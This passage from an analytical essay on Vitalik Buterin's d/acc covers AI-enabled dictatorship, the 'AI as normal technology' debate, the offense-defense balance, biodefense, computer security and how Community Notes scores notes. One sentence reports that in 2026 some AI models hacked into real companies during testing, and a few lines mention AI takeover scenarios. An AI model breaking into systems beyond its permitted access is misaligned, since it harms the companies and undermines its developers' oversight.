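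In 2023 OpenAI served over 100 million customers with about 500 employees. Buterin fears that the same kind of technology would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, control a whole country. OpenAI's example shows how few people a large organization may need, but the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's customers want its service, while a dictator's subjects may resist.

Another limit on rulers has been that soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Buterin says such people have prevented nuclear wars, allowed the opening of the Berlin Wall and saved lives during the Holocaust. Robots wouldn't refuse, and he imagines a dictator who gets drunk at 10 p.m., gets angry at people on Twitter at 11 and has an invasion fleet across the border before midnight. Rulers have also had to give their people a reason for war, and even a flimsy one takes time to prepare. Nielsen says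 he had largely missed this point before he read the essay.

Soldiers' refusal to obey was never a reliable protection, since many have carried out terrible orders, but Buterin's argument only requires that it sometimes worked. His suggestion that a regime could last forever is harder to support. Dictatorships have also fallen because they lost wars or ran out of money, and better surveillance at home wouldn't prevent either. A permanent regime would probably have to control the whole world. Buterin has this case in mind when he says that opponents would have no distant corner left in which to regroup.

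Nielsen is puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft don't behave much worse, given that they know far more about their users than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about East Germans. He considers the usual explanations, that companies have no prisons and that customers can leave, but finds them unconvincing in many ways. Something evidently restrains these companies, and it would be useful to know whether it would also restrain a government.

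Researchers seem to take the danger of authoritarian control through AI more seriously than a machine revolt. In the latest AI Impacts survey, Portfolio reports, around 70% were substantially or extremely concerned that authoritarian rulers would use AI to control their populations, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover, but he told TVW that centralized control of AI is the biggest danger.

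### Is AI a normal technology?

Other critics think AI doesn't need an exception. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they accept that AI may change the world. But they see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

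Their main argument is that AI will change the world slowly. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and then other people have to adopt the products and reorganize their work. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had hardly affected productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

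Progress is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned to play board games in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because engineers couldn't let them learn from millions of crashes. Hospitals found that a tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. Its developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that comes too late to warn the doctor.

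If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the pattern of version N and version N+1 should work for AI too, since people will see most problems while there is still time to fix them. The strongest disagreement came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can stay safe by controlling AI without giving it the right goals.

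The two sides later found that they disagreed less about the near future than about what follows it. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, agree that AI will behave mostly like a normal tool unless somebody builds strong artificial general intelligence, an AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* likewise concedes that the job market may still be recognizable in 2035, but argues that a technology can leave it recognizable and still change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention did.

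Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the risks of AI come mainly from its use rather than its development. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence against this claim, because some models hacked into real companies while their developers were still testing them. But people noticed and could respond, as one would expect with a normal technology.

A reader who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology has little reason to fear extinction or life as a pet, since both depend on superintelligence. The argument about the emperor still holds, however, because dictators can misuse a normal tool. Narayanan and Kapoor advise making society more resilient, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do much more harm than good if AI turns out to be normal. Buterin also wants defenses that would be useful in either case, and he says d/acc would make sense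 even if most fears about AI proved unfounded.

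## What does the "d" stand for, and what holds its meanings together?

Buterin wrote in 2023 that the "d" could stand for many things, particularly defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. In the heading above that passage, he left out democracy and joined the other three with "or". In 2025 he put all four into one phrase, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration."

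The change from "or" to "and" matters more than the missing word. A reader of the 2023 heading could take the meanings as alternative names for one idea. In the 2025 phrase they are separate requirements, so a technology can meet one and fail another.

### The four requirements

A technology is defensive if it makes protection easier relative to attack. An air filter is defensive because it removes viruses from a room and is almost useless to someone who wants to spread them. A laboratory method for making viruses more contagious is not defensive, even if the scientists who use it hope to learn something about vaccines.

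A technology is decentralized if it works without giving more power to a central authority. The published vaccine recipe in Buterin's 2042 story meets this requirement. Spam filtering doesn't, because it drove most people to a few large email providers. The filtering protects them fairly well, but Buterin notes that it has become very hard to start a new provider or run your own.

"Democratic" is harder to define. Buterin contrasts technologies that spread power with rule by an elite that decides what is "true, false, good or evil on behalf of everyone." The word therefore seems to mean that people can take part in the decisions that affect them. One tool for this is pol.is, which looks for points on which otherwise hostile groups agree. Buterin admits that critics could accuse him of "shoehorning" for classing such tools as defense, since they help well-meaning people reach agreement and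 don't protect anyone from an attacker. He suggests calling this part of d/acc "democracy acceleration."

Carbonvote, an early polling tool for Ethereum users, did worse on this requirement because it counted coins instead of people. In a famous 2016 coin vote, one supporter held more coins than all the opponents combined, as Buterin recalled in his *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*. No central authority decided the result, so a system can be decentralized without being very democratic. A system can also be democratic but quite centralized, as when voters elect a government that runs a single national health agency.

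"Differential" describes the order in which technologies arrive, so no technology can be differential by itself. Encryption that quantum computers can't break arrives in the right order if people adopt it before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break current encryption. Custom DNA is more worrying. Buterin says a customer can already design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and have the DNA shipped within five days. If that service spreads faster than the means of screening requests, the technologies have arrived in the wrong order.

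### Why easy defense might lead to freedom

Buterin argues that these requirements belong together because free and decentralized government survives best where defense is easy. He expects easy attack to lead to a war of all against all, and then to rule by the strongest.

If fifty riders can burn any one of a hundred farming villages on a plain, no village can protect itself, so each has a reason to pay whoever commands the most riders. That commander has little reason to ask for the villagers' consent. If the same villages were in steep valleys, where ten people can hold a mountain pass, his protection would be worth much less, and the villagers could refuse it if he asked too much.

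Switzerland is Buterin's main example. Its provinces, the cantons, have a great deal of power, voters decide major questions in referendums, and many people don't know who the president is. Buterin credits clever politics for part of the country's survival and mountains for much of the rest. The mountains helped protect it when the Axis powers surrounded it during the Second World War.

He takes another example from the political scientist James C. Scott. *The Art of Not Being Governed* describes Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where people lived for centuries beyond the reach of the valley kingdoms. Scott ends his account around the mid-twentieth century, because by then roads, aircraft and telephones had let governments reach the hills. That fits Buterin's view that technology can change the landscape in either direction.

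Water protects islands from invasion as mountains protect Switzerland. Buterin draws on the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts sea powers with land powers. He thinks people do best where voluntary trade is easy and invasion is hard, and he sees both conditions in Switzerland and in island states. He calls the Eurasian steppe "the exact opposite of a governance utopia." On that open grassland, a people had to conquer its neighbors or expect to be conquered by them.

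These cases make the idea easy to understand, but Buterin chose them because they fit. Denmark and the Netherlands are free countries even though they are flat. Japan is an island country, but the shoguns ruled it strictly and kept most foreigners out. Even Switzerland did not let women vote in national elections until 1971. Geography may improve the chances of free government, but a handful of examples can't show by how much.

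### What political science supports

Political scientists have studied part of this argument for decades. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is a classic treatment. The security dilemma is that when one country arms itself to feel safer, its neighbors usually feel less safe and may arm too, even if nobody wants a war.

Jervis argued that the dilemma is much milder when defense has the advantage, meaning it is easier to hold your own territory than to destroy the other side's army and take its land. One way to judge this is by how much a country must spend to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack.

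Suppose one country spends an extra $100 million, and each side can restore its safety by spending 30% of the other's latest increase. The replies are $30 million, $9 million, $2.7 million and so on, so the two countries add only about $143 million in total. If each side has to spend 150% of the other's increase, the replies are $150 million, $225 million and $338 million, and they keep growing.

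Much of what Jervis wrote supports Buterin. He thought that small countries could hold off large ones when defense had the advantage, and that oceans, wide rivers and mountains helped give defense that advantage. He also observed that rulers tend to crush rivals at home, such as feudal barons, when conquest is easy.

But Jervis was mainly explaining peace between countries, which is different from freedom within them. Mountains protect a dictatorship from invasion as well as they protect a democracy, and may make it harder for anyone to rescue its people.

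His account of Britain also complicates the case of the islands, whose easy trade Buterin admires. Britain's trade and colonies made it less secure than an island would otherwise be. They required a navy strong enough to prevent a blockade, and such a navy inevitably threatened any other country with valuable trade.

Jervis also distinguished between whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether anyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The clearest defensive weapons are those that can't move, such as forts. Russia's wide railway tracks are another example, because they made it harder for an invader to bring in supplies by train. Mountains are clearly defensive by this standard, but most technologies aren't, because people can carry them across a border or copy them. Buterin's examples from geography therefore make defense look simpler than it usually is.

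Even a fort can help an aggressor. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that once his country had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer enter Germany, and would change their foreign policies. By protecting Germany from France, the forts would leave it freer to threaten other countries.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

Experts have often misjudged whether offense or defense had the advantage. Before 1914, most European leaders expected the next war to be quick and easy for the winner, but trenches and machine guns produced a deadlock. The French and British concluded that defense would dominate the next war too, but in 1940 German tanks broke through in France.

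Scholars have studied the first of these mistakes in its own right. A reader on the theory from the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, devotes a whole part to it, beginning with Stephen Van Evera's essay on what he called the "cult of the offensive." Even after a war, it can be unclear whether offense or defense had the advantage. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early studies suggested that cheap missiles had given the advantage back to the defender. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to make a firm judgment.

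Jack Levy, another political scientist, went further in 1984. He found that scholars had used the term "offense-defense balance" to mean several different things, and considered the concept too vague to be much use in its existing form. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann replied in 1998 that analysts could measure the balance if they defined it as a ratio of costs and applied it to a particular pair of countries.

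Software and biology are unlikely to be easier to assess than tanks, which generals could inspect. Buterin can still choose projects for a fund such as Balvi without an exact measurement, because he only needs to be right about fairly clear cases, and an air filter is much more clearly defensive than a tank. The difficulty is more serious for any claim that the whole world is becoming safer for defenders, or that d/acc could make it so.

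### The problem of castles

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, European builders improved fortresses faster than attackers improved the means of destroying them. Easier defense did not lead directly to freedom for peasants, because lords used their castles to protect their own power over the people who lived outside the walls.

Buterin himself raises the example, saying he wants defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism." He doesn't explain the difference, but it is probably who controls the protection. A mountain range shields everyone in the valley and nobody can exclude others, whereas a castle is expensive and its owner decides who may come inside when the enemy arrives.

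Castles decentralized power, in a sense, because a king had trouble controlling barons he couldn't easily besiege. Hardly anyone would call the result democratic, though. By the end of the fifteenth century, guns could break the old fortresses, and the barons lost much of their protection.

So defense can be easy for a ruling class without being easy for the people it rules. This weakens Buterin's claim that defense and free government have "an inherent tie", and explains why he can't promote defense without the other requirements. A warlord's air-defense system is more like a castle, while a cheap air filter that a family can build from published plans is more like a mountain.

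### Gitcoin's experiment with punishment

Buterin sees another connection between defense and freedom in how communities deal with people who do harm. He bases this view partly on an experiment at Gitcoin, a platform where Ethereum users donate to projects and a shared fund adds matching money.

Gitcoin used quadratic funding, a formula that favors projects with many small donors. The formula adds the square roots of the donations and squares the sum. If a hundred people give $1 each, the result is $10,000, while a single donation of $100 yields only $100. The fund could rarely afford these amounts, so Gitcoin scaled them down.

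In the fourth round, a Twitter account called Antiprosynthesis received $13,813. Some users loved the account, but others thought it did harm. In his review of that round on HackerNoon, Buterin pointed out that a Twitter account advertises itself by doing its work, while a team of programmers has to find publicity separately. He also saw a gap in the system, which let donors show that they considered something a public good but not that they considered it a public bad. He later wrote that such a system, taken to an extreme, would fund both sides of a war.

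He proposed negative contributions, which let people pay to reduce the money that a project received. *Negative votes in quadratic funding* presents them as a natural extension of quadratic funding. It starts from quadratic voting, which already lets a person cast *n* votes for or against something at a cost of *n*². In the simplest version of the funding formula, you subtract the square root of each negative contribution. If ten people give a project $4 each, the total is (10 × 2)², or $400. If three opponents then pay $4 each against it, the total falls to (20 − 6)², or $196, so they remove more than half of the project's money by spending $12.

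Gitcoin tried negative contributions in its fifth round, in spring 2020, for media projects but not for technical ones. Hardly anyone used them. In a review that HackerNoon republished as *Reviewing the Gitcoin Grants Round 5* (2020), Buterin judged that they had almost no effect on the results. But some users disliked the idea so much that they deliberately gave money to every project that had received a negative contribution. Gitcoin later wrote in its archive that negative voting "didn't fare well."

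Buterin concluded from this that communities handle rewards much better than punishments, which is why mob justice is the standard example of decentralized government going wrong. Even very democratic organizations often let a central board decide how to deal with bad behavior. A community that relies heavily on punishment will therefore tend to give somebody the power to punish.

Tolerance is often a better answer, and Buterin considers this one of the deep reasons to value freedom. But people can't tolerate everything, and here he sees a role for defensive technology. If computers are more secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch each hacker. If users can more easily block people they don't want to hear, they have less reason to fight over censorship. If vaccines arrive sooner, officials have less reason to go after people who spread a disease. He admits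 this doesn't work everywhere, because nobody wants to live in a world where everyone has to wear body armor.

The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad lesson. Many opponents told Buterin that they would mind negative contributions less if Gitcoin hid them, which suggests they objected to public shaming at least as much as to the penalty. He also believed in 2020 that the system would eventually need some filter for bad projects. After the next round, his list of unsolved problems still included funding for projects that part of the community considers very harmful.

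Some communities do punish well. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied a village in the Swiss Alps whose residents had limited grazing on their shared pasture for centuries and fined people who broke the rules. They knew one another and could easily count cows, which probably helped. Strangers on the internet have neither advantage, so Buterin may be right about the communities he knows best.

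### Dropping one element at a time

In the 2025 essay, Buterin explains the combination by asking what would happen if people gave up part of it. He groups "differential" with "defensive" and "decentralized" with "democratic", and treats acceleration as the third element.

Without differential defense, d/acc becomes something like e/acc with power spread more widely. Some people who take this approach call themselves d/acc but, according to Buterin, describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Others are enthusiastic about decentralized AI but, in his opinion, don't pay enough attention to defense.

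He accepts that their approach may prevent a dictatorship by the particular group they fear. But if a hundred groups can each do terrible damage, everyone lives with a constant risk of catastrophe. Sooner or later one group may offer to protect the rest and then stay in charge permanently. Giving AI to many owners also doesn't prevent AIs from taking power from humans in general.

Fear of retaliation arguably kept the peace between the nuclear superpowers, which someone could cite as a reason to work on offense. But deterrence requires knowing whom to retaliate against. Buterin points out that someone could release an engineered virus without anyone being able to tell who made it, so deterrence would be much less reliable against such an attack.

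If people give up decentralization and democracy to protect themselves from one another, they may be left exposed to whoever is in charge. Buterin quotes a hypothetical scenario by Nick Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. Such a system might prevent many attacks, but it would give enormous power to the people who run it.

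He regards central control as a matter of degree and includes milder forms, such as biotechnology companies that resist public scrutiny of food and vaccines. His main objection is that central authorities can cause the danger themselves. He cites the possibility that government-funded research started the Covid pandemic, and the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the virus spreads through the air. Whether research started the pandemic is still in dispute. The WHO's delay was a real failure, but it doesn't prove that a less centralized system would have done better.

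The third possibility is to keep decentralized defense and give up acceleration. Buterin thinks this would sacrifice too many of the benefits of growth. He also thinks it would be unstable unless a totalitarian government enforced it, because whoever found a deniable way to keep advancing would get ahead. He concedes that holding back has sometimes worked. In his view, Europeans have healthier food than Americans, and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have succeeded so far, but he doesn't think such successes can last forever.

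This exercise explains well why each element is there. It is less useful for settling real disagreements, because few people ignore an element completely. For example, someone may want both a temporary halt to the most dangerous AI research and faster work on vaccines. Buterin's comparison shows what is wrong with caring nothing about acceleration, but not how much acceleration is enough.

### A defense that only a state can run

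The requirements conflict when only a powerful organization can provide some kind of protection. For example, if a country's neighbor regularly fires rockets at its towns, the government could build a missile defense network of radars and interceptors that shoots down most of the rockets.

A rocket interceptor looks defensive because it can't occupy a neighbor's land, but it may be an expensive kind of defense. If a rocket costs $1,000 and an interceptor costs $50,000, the defender spends fifty times as much as the attacker, although that may be worth it when the rocket would have hit an apartment building.

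The network isn't decentralized. A village can't build one, and a single command has to watch the whole sky and react within seconds. If interceptors run short, someone at the center has to choose which towns to protect. An elected parliament could supervise that choice, so the network could still be democratic.

In 2023 Buterin counted such systems as defensive technology, but he thought resilient infrastructure was more underrated, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. This suggests looking first for protection that people can run themselves. Local supplies of food and electricity would help a town survive a long war, but they wouldn't stop a rocket, so sometimes there is no good substitute for such systems.

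In 2025 Buterin added that technology should keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge. If a bad government inherited the network, it would still protect the people who live under that government, but it might also encourage their rulers to attack a neighbor, since they would have less to fear from retaliation. Similarly, Jervis notes that Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 would have been impossible without the antiaircraft missiles that covered its troops.

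Since Buterin sees central control as a matter of degree, his readers can also ask for a less centralized version of the network. The country could divide the command among several bodies, publish the results, or require parliament to renew the network's powers every year. These steps would help, but a village still could not run the network.

Neither essay shows how to weigh the requirements against each other. If the network would save 500 lives a year but also make the army much more powerful at home, one reader could cite Buterin to support it because it is defensive, and another could cite him to oppose it because it is centralized. The most natural reading is that he would tolerate the network but would rather spend his own money on something else.

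### Blurred edges

Buterin concedes that some technologies fall on both sides of the line, and notes that the same technology may play different roles at different times. He compares "defense" with "freedom". High taxes reduce freedom in one sense because the government takes people's money, but may increase it in another because people have less to fear from illness or losing a job. He thinks this ambiguity is a reason to understand the principle of freedom better rather than discard it, and he says the same about defense.

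Jervis recounts that diplomats had almost the same argument at the disarmament talks of the 1930s. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could recognize the clear cases even if nobody could draw an exact line. Jervis largely agreed with Simon, but the talks failed.

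Some of the unclear cases are very important. Buterin classifies nuclear weapons as favoring offense. Jervis agreed that no country could defend itself against them, but he thought their effect was much the same as if defense had the advantage, because each superpower could deter an attack fairly cheaply as long as enough of its missiles would survive to strike back. Buterin and Jervis could agree on every fact about the weapons and still classify them in opposite ways, depending on whether they were considering how much damage an attack would do or how likely one was.

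An earlier negotiation went better. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. The agreement was meant to leave each country strong enough to defend itself but too weak to attack the other. Forts are about as defensive as a technology can be, but banning them on these islands helped achieve this aim, because fortified bases near Japan would have made it easier for an American fleet to attack.

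## Which technologies does it want to speed up?

Most of the technologies Buterin wants to speed up are easier to classify than battleships or island forts. He first separates the world of atoms (physical things) from the world of bits (information). He then splits the world of atoms by size into macro, which covers missiles, power lines and food supplies, and micro, which covers biology and, later on, nanotechnology.

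Buterin divides digital defense into cyber defense and info defense, depending on how hard it is for people to agree, at least in principle, who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers cases where nearly everyone agrees, such as when someone breaks into your computer and empties your account. If someone instead posts a claim about a war that you think is false, other people may think it is true and that you are the one spreading lies, so protection in such cases is info defense.

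A computer can check a digital signature without asking for anyone's opinion, but it can't check in the same way whether a post is misleading. Info defense therefore has to draw on the judgment of many people, and its designers have to decide whose judgment counts.

### Keeping a town running

In the macro part of the map, Buterin emphasizes resilient infrastructure more than missile defense, because he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. A town hundreds of miles from any explosion could still run out of fuel, medicine and food.

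Local production would help with this only up to a point. If smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun for years, as some climate models predict, crops would fail on the town's own farms too. Its people would need stored food, or food that grows without much sunlight.

Buterin's main example of resilience is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which he considers crucial to keeping Ukraine online during the first year and a half of the full-scale war. A Starlink user needs only a dish, electricity and a view of the sky, whereas a mobile network needs working towers, cables and power along the whole route. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he wished for a "Starlink of electricity" that would give every home and village independent solar power, and for local production of food and perhaps vaccines.

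Starlink is a better example of defense than of decentralization, because one company owns all the satellites and can decide where they provide service. A village with its own solar panels and batteries depends less on others. It will eventually need new panels, but they last for decades, so a broken supply chain would hurt it much less than it would hurt a village that burns diesel.

Buterin also sees some defensive value in settling other planets, since a self-sufficient colony could survive a disaster on Earth. Even if no colony succeeds, he expects that trying to build one will teach engineers how people can live without long supply chains.

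Weapons are a harder case. Buterin said in the 80,000 Hours interview that Ukraine, which has hardly any navy, cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Islands would be much harder to invade if they could all do the same. He is still wary of military work, because an engineer who joins to help Ukraine can't control who will use the technology in the next war. Tools for local self-sufficiency appeal to him partly because they are unlikely to help an attacker much.

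### Clean air and fast vaccines

Buterin expects more pandemics because people increasingly live in cities, fly more often and keep animals on crowded farms. Measles, for example, probably evolved from a cow virus less than 3,000 years ago. Bioengineering adds the risk that somebody will make a deadly virus on purpose.

He has been able to act on this worry because the Shiba Inu coins he gave to CryptoRelief sold for much more than he expected. He told 80,000 Hours that he had thought CryptoRelief would get at most about $25 million for them, but it got about $470 million. CryptoRelief spent over half of that on its own work in India, and another part went to Balvi.

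Balvi's projects are meant to stop an outbreak at several stages, starting with early detection. Cities can test their sewage for unusual pathogens, and analysts can look for sudden clusters of people reporting illness online. Balvi has funded EPIWATCH, which searches open data for signs of epidemics. Buterin thinks good analysis of this kind might have revealed Covid a month sooner. Because volunteers and foreign researchers can do it too, a government would struggle to hide an outbreak in its own country. But sewage tests work best on viruses whose genetic sequence is already familiar, so a modified version of Covid would be much easier to detect than an entirely new virus.

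The next stage is cleaning indoor air. Covid spreads mainly indoors, where particles carrying the virus can float long after the person who exhaled them has left. Filters trap these particles. Far-UVC lamps, which Balvi has paid researchers to develop, produce a kind of ultraviolet light that damages viruses but barely penetrates human skin. A building's owner can install either without waiting for the government to act, and both protect visitors who distrust vaccines or haven't heard about the outbreak.

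D/acc also wants to speed up vaccine development. Balvi has supported two vaccine developers, RaDVaC and PopVax, on its usual condition that the work be open source. Buterin is especially interested in vaccines that people can spray up their own noses. They don't require a needle or a specialist, and he thinks they may be better at stopping transmission, because the coronavirus enters through the nose. He wants people around the world to have a locally made vaccine or other preventive treatment within a month of a pandemic's start.

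He even imagines a machine in every village that can print vaccines. A machine that flexible might also make something dangerous, so it seems sensible to keep some limits on it that an air filter wouldn't need.

Balvi has also funded cheap rapid tests, masks and research on Long Covid. In 2024 Buterin complained that many basic measures would need at most $5 billion of government money and no coercion, but still weren't happening. By January 2025 he saw progress on open-source vaccines and growing recognition that indoor air matters, although he conceded that the leading vaccine projects were still proprietary.

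### The 2042 outbreak in numbers

In Buterin's imagined outbreak of 2042, the virus disappears only because several measures combine, each removing part of the transmission that the others leave. He gives no transmission rates, so the figures here are illustrative, except for his assumption that 60% of people follow the advice.

Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody took precautions. If filters halve transmission, that number falls to 1.5. Buterin guessed at a similar effect in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying cleaner air could cut a rate of 18 to nine or less. Now suppose 60% of people respond to their tester's result by wearing a mask or staying home, and that this cuts the infections they pass on by 60%. That prevents 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the remaining infections, leaving 64%.

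3 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.96

Stopping the outbreak would take both measures. If 100 people are infected at the start, the tenth round of transmission brings about 5,800 new infections with only filters, about 68,000 with only masks and staying home, and 66 with both. With both, the outbreak ends after about 2,500 cases.

However, a rate of 0.96 is too high for the disease to disappear within two months, as it does in Buterin's story. If each round of transmission takes five days, two months is only 12 rounds, and 100 new infections per round would fall only to about 61. For 10,000 to fall to one in that time, each infected person would have to infect fewer than 0.5 others on average. The filters in his story must therefore work better than in this example, or the virus must spread less easily.

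Multiplying the effects also assumes they are independent. If the people who ignore their testers spend their evenings in bars without air filters, the virus could keep spreading among them even if the average looks safe.

The same measures wouldn't stop the worst virus that Buterin described in the interview, which had a transmission rate of 18 and a death rate of 45%. They would reduce the transmission rate to 5.76, so something else would have to prevent about 83% of the remaining infections. For that he relies on a vaccine that scientists could design and make within days, while the filters slowed the spread.

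### Locks and identities

Buterin agrees with many security experts that computer security is terrible, but he thinks it has improved more than people realize. Many of the improvements he lists limit how much an attacker gains from one break-in.

For example, many phones now contain a secure chip that runs its own small operating system. The chip can store the key to your money and approve payments without exposing the key to the rest of the phone, so malicious software there can't simply copy it. Browsers protect files in a similar way through sandboxing, which means running a program in a closed area where it can't freely read what's on your computer. People used to install Photoshop, but they can now run it in a browser, where it has much less access to their computer.

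Hardened operating systems are designed to secure the whole device. GrapheneOS does this for phones. QubesOS divides a computer into separate compartments, so opening an infected attachment in one need not expose the bank details in another. In 2023, Buterin found QubesOS less convenient than GrapheneOS. He also wants people to log in with physical devices instead of relying on passwords, which are hard to remember and easy for others to overhear.

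These tools mostly leave the user in control. Anyone can inspect the code of GrapheneOS, but you usually have to trust the manufacturer of a secure chip. You are also trusting the few companies that make the most popular browsers.

Zero-knowledge proofs address the problem of one attacker pretending to be a million visitors to a website. Many websites try to prevent this by asking people to click on pictures of fire hydrants, which AI can probably do better than people. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that these tests especially burden people who hide their location or live in countries that rich countries consider suspicious, including much of Africa and Latin America.

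His alternative is a zero-knowledge proof based on your passport data, together with a code your phone computes from the same data. If you try to register twice, the phone produces the same code, so the website can reject the second attempt, but it can't work out your name from the code. If the phone includes the website's address in the calculation, two websites can't compare codes to track you.

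Zupass, an early application of zero-knowledge proofs, let hundreds of people prove that they lived at Zuzalu and vote there anonymously. Zuzalu was a temporary community that Buterin's circle set up in Montenegro in 2023. Thousands later used Zupass for tickets to an Ethereum conference. By January 2025, Buterin could cite uses of zero-knowledge proofs in government identity systems and social media.

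The method hides citizens' identities from websites, but it still depends on whoever issues those identities. A dishonest government could print passports for thousands of imaginary citizens. People can also sell their identities. Worldcoin gives IDs to people who have their eyes scanned, and Buterin gave the example of someone going to a village in Ghana and buying these IDs for $35 each, or $35,000 for a thousand.

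He is more confident about defense when it comes to using AI to find software bugs. If both attackers and defenders had a perfect bug finder, programmers could run it before releasing their code, and attackers would find nothing left to exploit. That would also rule out AI takeover scenarios that depend on hacking. But the argument works best for new software that somebody maintains, because attackers could still use the bug finder on, for example, an old hospital device that nobody updates.

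### How Community Notes scores a note

Buterin's favorite example of info defense is Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if it scores well enough.

An early version of the system recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why Twitter wanted to replace this rule. A misleading note can be very popular with people who already agree with it, and outside researchers had warned that organized groups could abuse the rule.

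The replacement is what researchers call a bridging algorithm, because it favors notes that people with different viewpoints approve of. It predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

- **μ** is how readily people rate notes helpful in general.
- **iᵤ** is how lenient this rater is.
- **iₙ** is how helpful people find the note after the formula accounts for their viewpoints. This is the note's score.
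- **fᵤ · fₙ** multiplies the rater's polarity, or viewpoint, by the note's. It is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

A computer looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings at once, without any input about people's politics. People who keep liking and disliking the same notes end up with similar polarities.

The computer also penalizes large numbers. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty's weight as 0.15 for leniency and helpfulness but only 0.03 for polarity. As a result, if viewpoint and quality could explain a note's popularity equally well, the computer attributes the popularity mostly to viewpoint. A note appears publicly if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and counts as unhelpful at −0.08 or below. Notes with scores in between need more ratings.

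In an invented case, two camps of raters have polarities of +1 and −1, μ is 0.3, and every rater is equally lenient, with iᵤ at zero. The scores below use these fixed values and apply the penalty once per rating.

| Note | Ratings | Share helpful | Polarity (fₙ) | Helpfulness (iₙ) | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 900 people in one camp like it, all 100 in the other dislike it | 90% | 0.51 | 0.17 | No |
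| B | 400 of 500 people in each camp like it | 80% | 0 | 0.43 | Yes |
| C | All 1,000 raters like it, but all are from one camp | 100% | 0.57 | 0.11 | No |

Without the penalty, note A would fit perfectly with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a polarity of 0.5. The prediction would be 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the camp that likes it and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the camp that dislikes it. The penalty lowers its helpfulness to 0.17. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) describes this general pattern, in which a one-sided note gets a large polarity and a small helpfulness score.

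Note C fails even though nobody dislikes it. Its ratings can't show whether it is good or merely partisan, and the lighter penalty on polarity leads the algorithm to treat it as partisan. The old 84% rule would have recommended A and C and rejected B.

When Buterin examined real notes, he found that those with extreme polarities were very partisan, on the left or the right. One of the most helpful notes identified a supposed picture of a drone show over Mexico City as AI-generated. He also recalled a note on a post by the novelist Stephen King, who said that Covid was killing over 1,000 people a day. According to the note, that was the figure for a month. The correction was politically convenient for one side, but people on both sides accepted it.

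Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter found that people who saw the selected notes were significantly less likely to reshare the posts. Twitter was testing its own product, but the study measured what people did as well as what they said.

The algorithm still measures agreement, not truth. Two camps can share a mistake, and a true note can fail because one camp refuses to accept it. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X also uses only one dimension of polarity, to avoid reading too much into limited data. A note could therefore win agreement from left and right while dividing people over something else, such as religion.

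X owns the platform that runs Community Notes and can change the rules, but anyone can inspect the public code and use it to recalculate the scores, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) did. That makes hidden favoritism harder. Meta's *Community Notes* page says the company has introduced a system of the same name on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, so more people now depend on a second company's choices as well.

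### When voters are the attackers

Groups can also organize against a note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a post in which the account Shadow of Ezra claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note refuting the claim earned a "helpful" rating in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its "helpful" status about a day after it appeared. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the campaign worked.

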